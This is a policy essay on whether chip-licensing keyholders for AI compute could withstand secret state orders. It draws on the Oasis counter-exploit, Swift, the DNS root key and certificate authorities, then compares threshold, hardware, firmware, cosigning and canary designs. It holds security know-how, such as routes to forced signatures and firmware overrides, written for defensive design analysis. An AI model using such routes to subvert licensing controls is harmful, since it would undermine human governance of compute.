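Oasis, an application run by the English company Oazo Apps, let people borrow cryptocurrency using other cryptocurrency as security. Customers' deposits were held in "vaults" on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Customers could let Oasis programs manage their vaults automatically. Oasis could replace those programs whenever four of twelve keyholders signed, an arrangement called a multisignature wallet, or multisig.

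In February 2022 an unknown hacker stole tokens worth more than $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Tai Mo Shan, a Cayman Islands company linked to the American trading firm Jump, replaced the money within a day. For almost a year the stolen coins were visible on the public ledger but out of reach, because only the hacker had the key. In January 2023 the hacker moved most of them into an Oasis vault and borrowed against them. Nine minutes after opening the vault, the hacker switched on an automatic safeguard against losses, which gave an Oasis program authority over the vault.

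On 16 February a group of security researchers told Oasis that its multisig could be used to take the coins back. Tai Mo Shan went to the High Court in London, which granted an urgent order on 21 February. The order required Oazo to take "all necessary steps as soon as reasonably practicable" to seize the coins, according to the law-firm article *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024). Nobody accused Oazo of wrongdoing. Fountain Court's *US$400m proceeds of a highly publicised crypto hack successfully recovered* (2024), an account from the claimant's barristers' chambers, describes the order as unusual and made in support of a lawsuit planned in New York.

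Oasis complied the same day. The ledger shows the steps, which an analyst at the research firm Blockworks reconstructed (Smith, in *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*):

1. Four of the twelve keyholders signed a transaction that added an outsider's address to the group.
2. The outsider used the multisig to cut the waiting period for changes to zero.
3. It replaced Oasis programs with its own, which gave it control of the hacker's main vault.
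4. It moved the coins and the debt into a new vault that the multisig owned, and did the same with a smaller vault.
5. It restored the original programs and left the group, 1 hour and 53 minutes after joining.

A wallet linked to Jump then supplied about $78 million to repay the hacker's loans. The recovered coins, worth about $225 million, or about $140 million after the repayment, went to a wallet controlled by Tai Mo Shan's solicitors, Kobre & Kim. Kobre & Kim (2024) estimated that Oasis could reach about 90 per cent of the stolen assets.

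The 30-minute waiting period was meant to give users time to react to a harmful change. White points out in *The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi* that it failed because the keyholders it was meant to slow down could also remove it. A licensing scheme for chips would have the same flaw if the signers of a new rule could also shorten the notice period for it.

Oasis said nothing publicly for three days. On 24 February Blockworks published what its analysts had found on the ledger, and Oasis confirmed the order 25 minutes later. Oasis said in a statement, reproduced in Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023), that it had acted "as required by law" through its multisig and a third party authorised by the court.

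White infers from the speed that Oazo did not contest the order, and suspects that it wanted one as cover for a step its users would dislike. That is a guess, but Oazo did stand to gain from a $10 million reward that Wormhole had offered for help in recovering the coins. Oazo later made a claim for the reward, which it settled confidentially in May 2023.

The courts took much longer to decide who owned the coins. Tai Mo Shan won a default judgment in New York in March 2024 because the hacker never appeared. In the High Court of England and Wales' *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited* (2024), Judge Pelling released the coins about 17 months after the seizure, when they were worth roughly $450 million to $500 million. He had earlier found it at least arguable that the coins were in England, because they were in the English solicitors' wallet (High Court of England and Wales' *Tai Mo Shan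 Limited v Persons Unknown* (2024)).

The court's order named the operating company and none of the twelve keyholders, and required the company to "procure" the transfers if it could not make them itself. White thinks the keyholders were probably Oazo employees. If so, having twelve different nationalities would have made little difference, because their employer could tell them to sign. Twelve independent keyholders could have refused if at least nine of them were outside the reach of English courts. Even then they might well have signed, since few people would risk much to protect a thief.

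Commentators disagreed about how much the case proves. In Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi*, Smith called the situation unique, and the venture investor Joe Coll stressed that it depended on a previously unknown vulnerability. White answered that many larger services also let a small group replace their programs, and doubted that group members facing ruin or prison would hold out. White has the better argument, because although Tai Mo Shan was lucky that the hacker chose Oasis, the power to replace the programs had been built in deliberately.

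### Swift's American copy

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. It is a Belgian cooperative owned by financial institutions around the world and overseen by the central banks of the G10 countries. Swift kept every message for 124 days at two centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, in case one site failed.

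After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded messages from Swift's American centre using administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues without a judge. Swift says it had "no option under US law but to comply", because the Treasury had served valid subpoenas on its US branch. Swift negotiated limits on what the Treasury could do with the data, according to Privacy International's *Europe's Privacy Commissioners rule against SWIFT*.

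The programme stayed secret until The New York Times and other newspapers revealed it in June 2006. The searches affected up to 7,800 financial institutions, according to The Register's *US violated world's privacy with secret SWIFT checks* (2006). Swift had not told its members, who own the company, the details of the requests, and later explained that doing so would have been inconsistent with its policy of not commenting on subpoenas. By that account, the policy was enough to keep the details from them, whether or not the law also required silence.

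In September 2006, nearly five years after the first subpoenas, the Belgian Privacy Commission found that Swift had broken Belgian data protection law by complying with them. Swift disputed the finding and said it was caught between Belgian privacy law and American counterterrorism law. European regulators also concluded that Swift's own controls over the Treasury's searches could not replace independent supervision.

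Swift then opened a centre in Switzerland, and from the beginning of 2010 it stored messages between European countries only in Europe. The Treasury could no longer collect those messages from the American centre, so the United States negotiated with the EU. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. In July it approved a version with stronger safeguards, which took effect on 1 August.

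Under the treaty, the Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request is tied to terrorism and as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves it, the request binds Swift in Europe as well as in the United States. Data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area is exempt.

The Treasury had reached equipment in the United States through Swift's American branch. The nationality of Swift's owners made no difference, because no owner had to approve the release of a message. The banks that jointly owned Swift could vote on how to run it, but they held no key to the messages. If the messages had been encrypted so that banks in several countries had to cooperate to read them, the American branch would have had nothing readable to hand over.

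Although moving the data did not end American access, it replaced a secret demand on one branch with a public negotiation in which an elected parliament could say no, and once did. A compute keyholder that moves its equipment out of a country might gain something similar, provided the state cannot order its local branch to fetch what it wants from abroad. The American courts' handling of the Chinese banks shows that such orders are a real risk.

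### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010 its central directory, the root zone, has carried digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names, can detect forged answers. Resolvers' trust in these signatures depends on one signing key, the root key. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates domain names, is responsible for the root key, and its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates it.

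The American company Verisign signs the directory every day with a key separate from the root key (Wessels, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, 2025). The root key signs Verisign's public keys rather than the directory itself, so resolvers accept them.

This signing happens about four times a year, at ceremonies that alternate between Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file of the public keys for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN and Verisign staff attend with outside auditors and volunteers from the internet community. The participants check that the file matches what Verisign sent, and a tamper-resistant device signs it. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live.

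The volunteers have two roles:

- **Crypto officers.** Each site has seven, and three must take part to activate the device. Their smartcards go into it one at a time.
- **Recovery key shareholders.** There are seven, and five of them can together restore access to the encrypted backups of the root key. They travel only in an emergency.

IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root zone, requires all the officers to be independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The first 14 officers came from 12 countries, including Benin, Nepal, Russia and Uruguay (DNSSEC Deployment's *ICANN names trusted community representatives*). Two of the seven in Virginia and one of the seven in California were listed as American, too few to activate the device at either site on their own.

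The officers have less power than these numbers suggest. Each officer takes home only a metal key to a safe deposit box, and the smartcard stays in the box at the site. The policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate its device. It also sets one PIN, 11223344, for all the cards and publishes it.

If the officers cannot come, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the boxes, film what they do and sign without them. Officers can also send their metal keys by courier. ICANN used remote-only attendance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The procedure plans for closed sites, absent officers, and stolen or lost keys, but not for a legal demand.

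These fallbacks make sense, because name lookups would start failing around the world if the signatures expired. But they mean that the officers are closer to witnesses than to veto holders. The United States could keep most of them away by refusing them visas, which IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells officers to hold if they need them.

### What American law could demand of the root key

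The root key doesn't decrypt anything, so a state would want it mainly for forgery. If the state could have a false key signed with the root key, it could give a chosen target false addresses that pass the signature check, sending the target's computer to a server the state chose. The state would need the existing root key, because resolvers that update automatically wait 30 days before they trust a new one, which would make using a new key slow and conspicuous.

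The US government has several possible legal routes to the root key, but none has been tested on it. Agents with a search warrant could seize the device, the cards and the backups from one building. Under the All Writs Act, a court might order PTI to sign in support of a warrant, as a magistrate judge ordered Apple to do in 2016. A Section 702 directive might work if ICANN or PTI counts as a provider under the broad 2024 definition. In a war or under threat of one, the president can take control of wire communication facilities under the Communications Act of 1934, but a court would have to decide whether a signing-key vault is one.

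Verisign would be easier to compel. It is an American company that signs the root zone every day with its own key, without any foreign officers present. The ceremony protects a different key, which is rarely used. If Verisign signed an altered copy of the zone for one target, that copy would pass the same checks.

No government is publicly known to have demanded the root key or a signature made with it. Two known demands on ICANN concerned the directory's contents. In 2014, Americans who had won damages from Iran over terrorist attacks tried to seize Iran's .ir domain through ICANN. ICANN fought them, and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favour because a transfer would have harmed third parties. In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN refused. Ukraine could only ask because ICANN is in California, whereas the American claimants could take it to court.

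A secret demand may have gone unnoticed, but using the root key covertly would be risky. Drilled boxes and broken seals would be obvious at the next ceremony at that site, probably within about six months. Foreign officers could then go home and talk, largely beyond the reach of an American gag order. The main benefit of their nationality is that it makes a forced signature at the root harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent one. An order to Verisign would not leave this physical evidence.

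The United States could easily forbid PTI to hold ceremonies, but it would have good reason not to. Once the existing signatures expired, lookups would fail for everyone whose resolver checks them, including Americans. Chip licences lack this protection, since a state can let one foreign data centre's licences lapse without harming its own data centres.

ICANN's contract with PTI keeps the main operations in the United States. A network engineer has proposed moving one of the two sites to Singapore or Switzerland, which would make it harder for the United States to stop the signing. But each site can sign alone, so the move would also give a second state everything it needs to force a signature. Splitting the sites between two countries would protect against forced signing only if the signing device needed something from both countries.

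A body that licensed AI chips could copy the ceremony and recruit officers from five countries, yet still be vulnerable to a single order from the country where its vault stands. If the officers instead took their signing cards home and signed there, a state would have to compel the officers themselves, and where they live would start to matter. Each officer would also have to deal alone with local laws on individual smartcard holders.

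## Which keyholder designs withstand a secret order

Web browsers rely on a design in which a state needs only one keyholder to obey. A browser accepts a website as genuine if a certificate authority, a company or public agency that checks who runs a site, has signed a certificate for it. Soghoian and Stamm (2010), in *Certified Lies*, counted 264 authorities that Microsoft's software trusted, 166 for Apple's and 144 for the Firefox browser. Any of them could sign a certificate for any site. A state could therefore order an authority on its territory to certify a false copy of a foreign bank's website, and then read what customers typed into it. The authority already had the equipment and would only have to skip the identity check.

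Soghoian and Stamm called this the compelled certificate creation attack. A state could demand a certificate for one site at a time, but they thought it would more likely demand an intermediate certificate, which would let it sign any number of others without the certificate authority's help or knowledge. Similarly, a state that obtained the signing key for chip licences, rather than one signed licence, could sign any number of licences without the keyholder's help or knowledge.

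Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any state had done this, but they found that Packet Forensics, an Arizona company, was marketing small interception devices suited to it. The computer scientist Matt Blaze thought the maturity of such products suggested that the practice was common, though a forged certificate would have been stronger evidence. Anyone with a copy of a forged certificate can see which authority signed it, and Soghoian and Stamm expected this to deter governments from using authorities they ran themselves.

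The browser accepts a certificate signed by any one of 264 authorities, each holding its own key, so every additional authority made the web easier to attack. Adding keyholders helps only if the number required to sign also rises.

### Counting the keyholders a state can reach

Let N be the number of keyholders, M the number of signatures that the chips require, and k the number of keyholders that a state, or a group of states acting together, can compel. To force an approval, the state or group must compel M keyholders. To block one, it must compel N − M + 1, which leaves only M − 1 able to sign. Both are impossible only when k is at most the smaller of M − 1 and N − M.

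*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that when M of N keyholders must sign, N − M of them can block a signature by refusing. The correct number is N − M + 1. If three of five must sign, two refusals still leave three willing signers, so blocking takes three refusals.

A bare-majority threshold gives the most protection, because M − 1 and N − M are then equal or differ by one. Seven keyholders with a threshold of four can withstand a state that reaches three of them, and adding an eighth keyholder doesn't raise that number. A state that reaches at least half of the keyholders can force an approval, a block or both, whatever the threshold.

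Suppose three of seven keyholders are in country A, two in B, one in C and one in D. The table shows what each country or group of countries could force.

| Acting together | Keyholders reached | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Nothing | Block |
| B | 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| C or D | 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| C and D | 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| B with C or D | 3 | Nothing | Block |
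| A with C or D | 4 | Approval or block | Block |
| B, C and D | 4 | Approval or block | Block |
| A and B | 5 | Approval or block | Approval or block |

With a threshold of four keyholders, no country can force an approval or stop the chips alone. Raising the threshold to five means a group needs one more keyholder to force an approval, but it also lets country A stop the chips by itself.

No threshold protects the scheme if A and B cooperate. Raising the threshold to six would stop them from forcing an approval, but B could then force a block without A's help. Lowering it to two would stop them from forcing a block, but B could then approve anything alone.

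Redistributing keyholders among the four countries doesn't help either, because the two countries with the most keyholders always have at least half of them. A scheme that must withstand any two countries acting together needs keyholders in at least five countries, for instance one in each with a threshold of three. To withstand any three, it needs keyholders in at least seven.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that any one of several major states could sign a device's operating licence, so nobody could switch the device off unless all of them refused to sign. The same rule lets one state force an approval, so it suits only uses that the others would tolerate. Very large training runs could require signatures from a majority of the states.

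Major states may reject a majority rule. According to the same paper, if a state had too few votes to block a rule, the others could pass one that slows down the type of chip it mainly uses, so it would probably insist on a veto. If every major state had a veto, any one of them could force a block. The paper adds that some people might welcome this, because AI development would then need the consent of every major state.

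### One keyholder signing two versions

A state can also make a keyholder sign two conflicting sets of rules. Suppose that four of seven keyholders must sign a set of rules, and that someone shows three honest keyholders a stricter set and three other honest keyholders an extension of the old one. If the state compels the seventh to sign both, each set has four signatures, and different data centres can run under different rules.

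If five of seven keyholders must sign, any two groups of five share at least three members. Honest keyholders won't sign both versions, so the state can get both signed only by compelling at least three keyholders. In general, a network needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f that misbehave arbitrarily, a result that *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) applies to public records. Seven keyholders can therefore tolerate two compelled members, one fewer than when the state only tries to force or block an approval.

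### Who counts as within reach

The arithmetic is certain, but designers have to estimate k, which depends on the demand as well as on where the keyholder lives. For example, Britain's key-disclosure law does not cover a British holder whose card only signs licences, but it does if the card also holds a decryption share. Designers therefore need a separate count for each state and each demand.

A keyholder can also count toward more than one state's total. A German institute with an office in Shanghai counts toward both Germany's and China's, and a keyholder with parents in a third country perhaps counts toward that country's too. Several keyholders may also count as one. If the twelve signers of the Oasis wallet worked for one company, as a critic suspected, an order to that company reached them all.

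Keyholders in allied states also need to be counted together. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades, and no public rule would stop them from asking each other for a signature. If four of a scheme's seven keyholders were in Virginia, London, Ottawa and Canberra, a cautious designer would treat those four as one group, even though they are in different countries.

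The count also assumes that every keyholder within reach obeys and keeps quiet. If, for illustration, each compelled keyholder independently had a 10 per cent chance of revealing the order, an order to one keyholder would stay secret 90 per cent of the time. Orders to four would all stay secret about 66 per cent of the time.

### Testing the simple arrangements

A single custodian is the weakest arrangement against all the powers described so far. The British, American, Australian and Chinese laws differ in what they can demand, but once one of them covers the custodian, the state needs nobody else's cooperation. A single custodian's best defence is to choose a country whose law does not clearly cover signatures, but that country can change its law.

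Spreading the keys among several holders in one country protects against thieves, dishonest employees and foreign governments. The home government can still serve an order on each holder, though it has to trust more people to keep the order secret.

Spreading keyholders across several countries forces a government to use diplomacy, treaties or pressure to get the signatures it lacks, subject to the arithmetic above. Blocking statutes add only limited protection.

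When only users hold the keys, as in Apple's Advanced Data Protection and Telegram's secret chats, the company has no keys to hand over, but a state can still order users to disclose theirs or order the company to change its software. This design does not work for licences that restrict a data centre, because a data centre that held the signing key could issue its own licences.

### Keys locked in hardware, licences that lapse, keys that no longer exist

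A tamper-resistant device that never releases its signing key defeats an order to hand over a copy of the key, but not an order to sign with it. Computer scientist Bryan Ford made this point in Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, writing about Apple's key during the San Bernardino dispute.

A device could go further and have no administrator, so that nobody could export the key, reset the device or change the conditions under which it signs. It could then be built to sign at most one licence a week, or to number everything it signs. A state could still seize the device and order the holder to enter the PIN, but it could not remove the limits. The drawback is that nobody could repair a fault or loosen a limit that turned out to be too strict. The maker is also a risk, because an update it signs might restore an administrator.

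Expiring licences limit the damage from a forced approval, because the state has to compel the keyholders again at every renewal, and each time one of them may refuse or disclose the order. But they also make it easier to force a block, because chips stop working if the keyholders are kept from signing renewals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a case in which a state bypasses the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's, so its data centres keep running while the others stop.

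No order can make someone use a master key they have destroyed. Destroying a decryption key is the most complete protection available, as long as no backup survives and the destruction comes before any order. Britain freezes changes during a review, which is a reason not to wait. It also presumes that people still have the keys they once held, which is a reason to document the destruction.

Destroying a signing key is more drastic, because every chip that needs the key stops for good once its licences run out. If the key approved firmware, nobody can fix security flaws either. One certificate authority told Soghoian and Stamm that its disaster plans covered court orders and included a "kill switch", which would let it move elsewhere and wipe its data centre. If it used the switch after receiving an order, a court could treat that as contempt or obstruction.

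### The manufacturer's key

If the manufacturer alone signs a chip's firmware, it can override any licensing scheme built on top. The steps are short:

1. When the chip powers up, permanent code inside it checks that the firmware has a valid signature from the manufacturer.
2. The firmware starts and reads the licence.
3. The firmware counts the valid signatures on the licence and lets the chip run if there are at least M.

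The manufacturer's firmware counts the signatures, so the manufacturer can change how it counts them. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the list of authorised signers and the number of signatures required are inputs to the check. New firmware could list one new key and require one signature. The chip would then accept licences from whoever held that key, even if all seven original keyholders had refused to sign.

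A state that can compel the manufacturer therefore needs to compel only the manufacturer to force an approval, however many keyholders the licence requires. Rollback protection doesn't help, because the altered firmware has a newer version number. It may even do harm, since a chip that has recorded the newer number can't be returned to the unaltered version.

Forcing a block through firmware is harder, because the chip's owner can decline to install the update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that licences could specify a minimum firmware version, which would push owners to install the update, but the keyholders would have to sign those licences.

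Car makers face the same concentration of risk. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a root key that authorises intermediate keys, which sign the vehicle firmware. Whoever obtains the signing keys can send malicious but validly signed firmware to a whole fleet. If a chip company arranges its keys this way, a state can serve its order on any office that controls an intermediate key.

The obvious remedy is to require several keyholders to sign firmware too, at least as many as must sign a licence. Permanent code in the chip has to enforce this rule, because an update could remove it from replaceable firmware. The drawback is that keyholders who can block a licence could then also block a security repair.

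Another remedy takes the licence check out of the firmware. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small circuits, spread across the chip, each check the licence against a public key built permanently into the silicon. A circuit whose allowance runs out disables a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each circuit uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. No update can change the public key, but this also means that if a state obtains the matching signing key, only new chips will end its access.

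A third possibility is to let the manufacturer sign updates but restrict what an update may do. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions, because engineers would have to get the permanent layer right the first time and define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to check.

None of these remedies protects against a manufacturer that builds a second key into the chip at the factory. Other parties can look for such a key by taking apart randomly chosen chips, but they need to agree on that inspection before the chips are sold.

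### Publishing every signature

Several designs try to make it impossible to use a key in secret, even if the state can make someone sign.

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but not change or remove them. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, was created in response to attacks on certificate authorities. Chrome expects proof that independent logs have recorded a website's certificate, and the site's owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

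Syta and colleagues point out that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency by stealing the keys of one certificate authority and two log servers, or by coercing signatures from them. Ford noted in 2016 that many certificate authorities and log operators were under US jurisdiction, so the US government could defeat Certificate Transparency with three orders.

A log also works only if someone can consult it. Browsers usually check the logs in full only after accepting a certificate, to avoid delaying the page. Altered software can switch the check off, and a state that controls a device or its internet connection can keep the device from reaching the log. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI had the phone and could have kept it offline. A data centre that receives its licences on a memory stick is in the same position.

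Witness cosigning, which Syta and colleagues proposed, puts the check before acceptance. It works as follows:

1. The signer publishes a list of independent witnesses and their public keys, and the device stores it.
2. Before issuing anything, the signer sends it to the witnesses.
3. Each witness records it, checks it for obvious inconsistencies and adds a signature.
4. The device accepts the item only if it has the signer's signature and those of enough witnesses, for example half of them.

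The device needs no internet connection, because the proof of publication comes with the item. An attacker who has the signer's key must either compel enough witnesses to stay silent or show them the forgery.

Collecting signatures one by one becomes too slow with more than about 256 witnesses. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree and merges their signatures into one, typically under 100 bytes. In tests that simulated long-distance delays, 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in about two seconds. Its designers tried groups of up to 33,000. They suggested that operators of the more than 1,000 top-level domains could cosign the internet's root zone, which would expose any secret use of the root key.

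Witnesses can notice two different versions of software with the same version number, or a version that its maker signed but never distributed, though they can't tell whether software contains a backdoor. Ford imagined Apple having to submit a special build labelled "11.2.1fbi". Witnesses for AI chips could similarly refuse to cosign an extension of old rules after they had seen newer ones.

The main legal question is what happens when a gag order conflicts with a design that requires witnesses to cosign firmware. If a state orders a manufacturer to sign special firmware and keep it secret, the chips will reject the firmware unless the manufacturer shows it to the witnesses. The manufacturer can truthfully reply that it cannot make the firmware work and also keep it secret. The state might then drop the order or accept publicity. It might also act earlier and forbid the manufacturer to adopt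 cosigning, and British notices on security changes would suit that purpose. No court is known to have considered the question.

Cosigning is less useful against a forced licence. The witnesses and the public would see that four keyholders had licensed a training run, but not that a state had compelled them. The other keyholders could ask the four for their reasons, and silence or a strange answer might make them suspicious. A forced block produces no signature, so the witnesses have nothing to record.

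Apple uses a related idea in Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests that are too large for a phone. As Apple described the system in 2024, the company lists every version of the servers' software in a public log, and a customer's device sends its request only to a server that can prove it is running a listed version. Apple promised to publish the software for outside inspection within 90 days of listing it. Apple's administrators cannot log in to a running server, and requests pass through another company's relay, which makes it hard to steer one person's data to a particular machine.

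An order could not easily make Apple spy on one customer through this system, because the altered server software would appear in the log. But Apple runs the log, and researchers might not see the software itself for up to three months. Apple also writes and signs the phone software that checks the log, so a state that could order an altered version for one phone would not need to change the server software.

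### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular statement that the publisher has received no secret order. If the statement stops appearing, readers may conclude that an order has arrived. Soghoian and Stamm mentioned canaries as a possible defence for certificate authorities but did not evaluate them.

In the United States, the legal argument for warrant canaries is that the government can order silence but cannot force anyone to publish a lie. A law professor made a similar argument for Apple in 2016, writing that making the company lie to a customer by signing the FBI's software "could be seen as a kind of compelled speech" (Freedom to Tinker, 2016). No published decision appears to settle whether a company may let a canary lapse after receiving an order. A judge could decide that letting it lapse is just another way of revealing the order.

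Other countries restrict warrant canaries more tightly. Australia forbids people to disclose whether a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records exists, so even a statement that there is none can be an offence. Britain's tipping-off offence probably covers a keyholder who deliberately stops publishing a canary.

A canary is also a poor signal. In 2016 Reddit's annual report omitted the previous year's statement that the company had never received a national security letter. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers could guess that Reddit had received a letter, but they learned nothing about what the government had demanded or whether Reddit had complied.

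If keyholders agree in advance to suspend anyone whose canary stops, a state could exploit the rule by serving a minor order on two of seven keyholders. If the other five suspended them and kept the threshold at four, the state would need to compel only two of the remaining five to block the group from acting, instead of four of the original seven. The rule is safe only if the group can replace a suspended keyholder quickly.

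### The designs compared

In the table, "fails" means that a state that can reach the holder gets what it wants. In the last column, "proved" means the result follows from arithmetic or standard cryptography, "observed" means it has happened in a real case or test, and "inferred" means it is based on reading laws and designs that nobody has tested this way.

| Design | Hand over the key | Sign | Withhold | If the order is secret | Basis |
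|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | Fails | Fails | Fails | Nobody else learns of it | Surrender of keys observed (Lavabit); the rest inferred |
| Keys held only by users | The company has none, but a state can order the user | Fails if the company signs altered software | Does not arise | Users may not notice altered software | Company's refusal observed (Telegram); the rest inferred |
| Threshold control in one country | Fails | Fails | Fails | More people have to keep quiet | Inferred |
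| Threshold control in several countries | Holds if k is below M | Holds if k is below M | Holds if k is at most N − M | Compelled keyholders still look independent | Numbers proved; k inferred |
| Key locked in hardware, no administrator | Holds for the key, but a state can seize the device | Fails, within the device's limits | Fails | Numbered signatures make a hidden one harder | Inferred |
| Licences that expire | The state can sign until the chips drop the key | A forced licence soon lapses | Fails sooner | A missing signature has no visible cause | Inferred |
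| Destroyed master key | Holds | Holds | Chips that need it stop for good | Works only if destruction came first | Holding proved if no copy survives |
| Any of these, if the manufacturer alone signs firmware | Fails for licences | Fails for licences | Owners can refuse the update | Altered firmware may reach only one data centre | Override proved; the order itself inferred |
| Witness cosigning | A surrendered key works only in public | The signature becomes public, but not the compulsion | No help | Holds unless the state reaches enough witnesses | Speed observed in tests; the rest inferred |
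| Warrant canary | No help | No help | No help | May warn others, if the law allows it | Ambiguity observed (Reddit); legality untested |

No design in the table holds in every column, so designers have to combine them. In one combination, seven keyholders in seven countries each keep a signing key in a device that never releases it. Four of them must sign a licence for a large training run, but any one can renew a licence for ordinary work. Five must sign new firmware or a change to the list of keyholders, and permanent code in the chip enforces this rule. Witnesses in many countries cosign everything.

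A single state can reach one or perhaps two of these keyholders, which isn't enough to force or block a licence. A group of three can't force a licence, but it can delay a firmware repair because only four signers would remain. Four states acting together can force a licence, but the licence and the four names would become public.

The combination still depends on the manufacturer having built the chips honestly, and on governments accepting a lock they cannot open alone. It also needs seven organisations with no offices, owners or staff in each other's countries, and finding them may be harder than doing the engineering.
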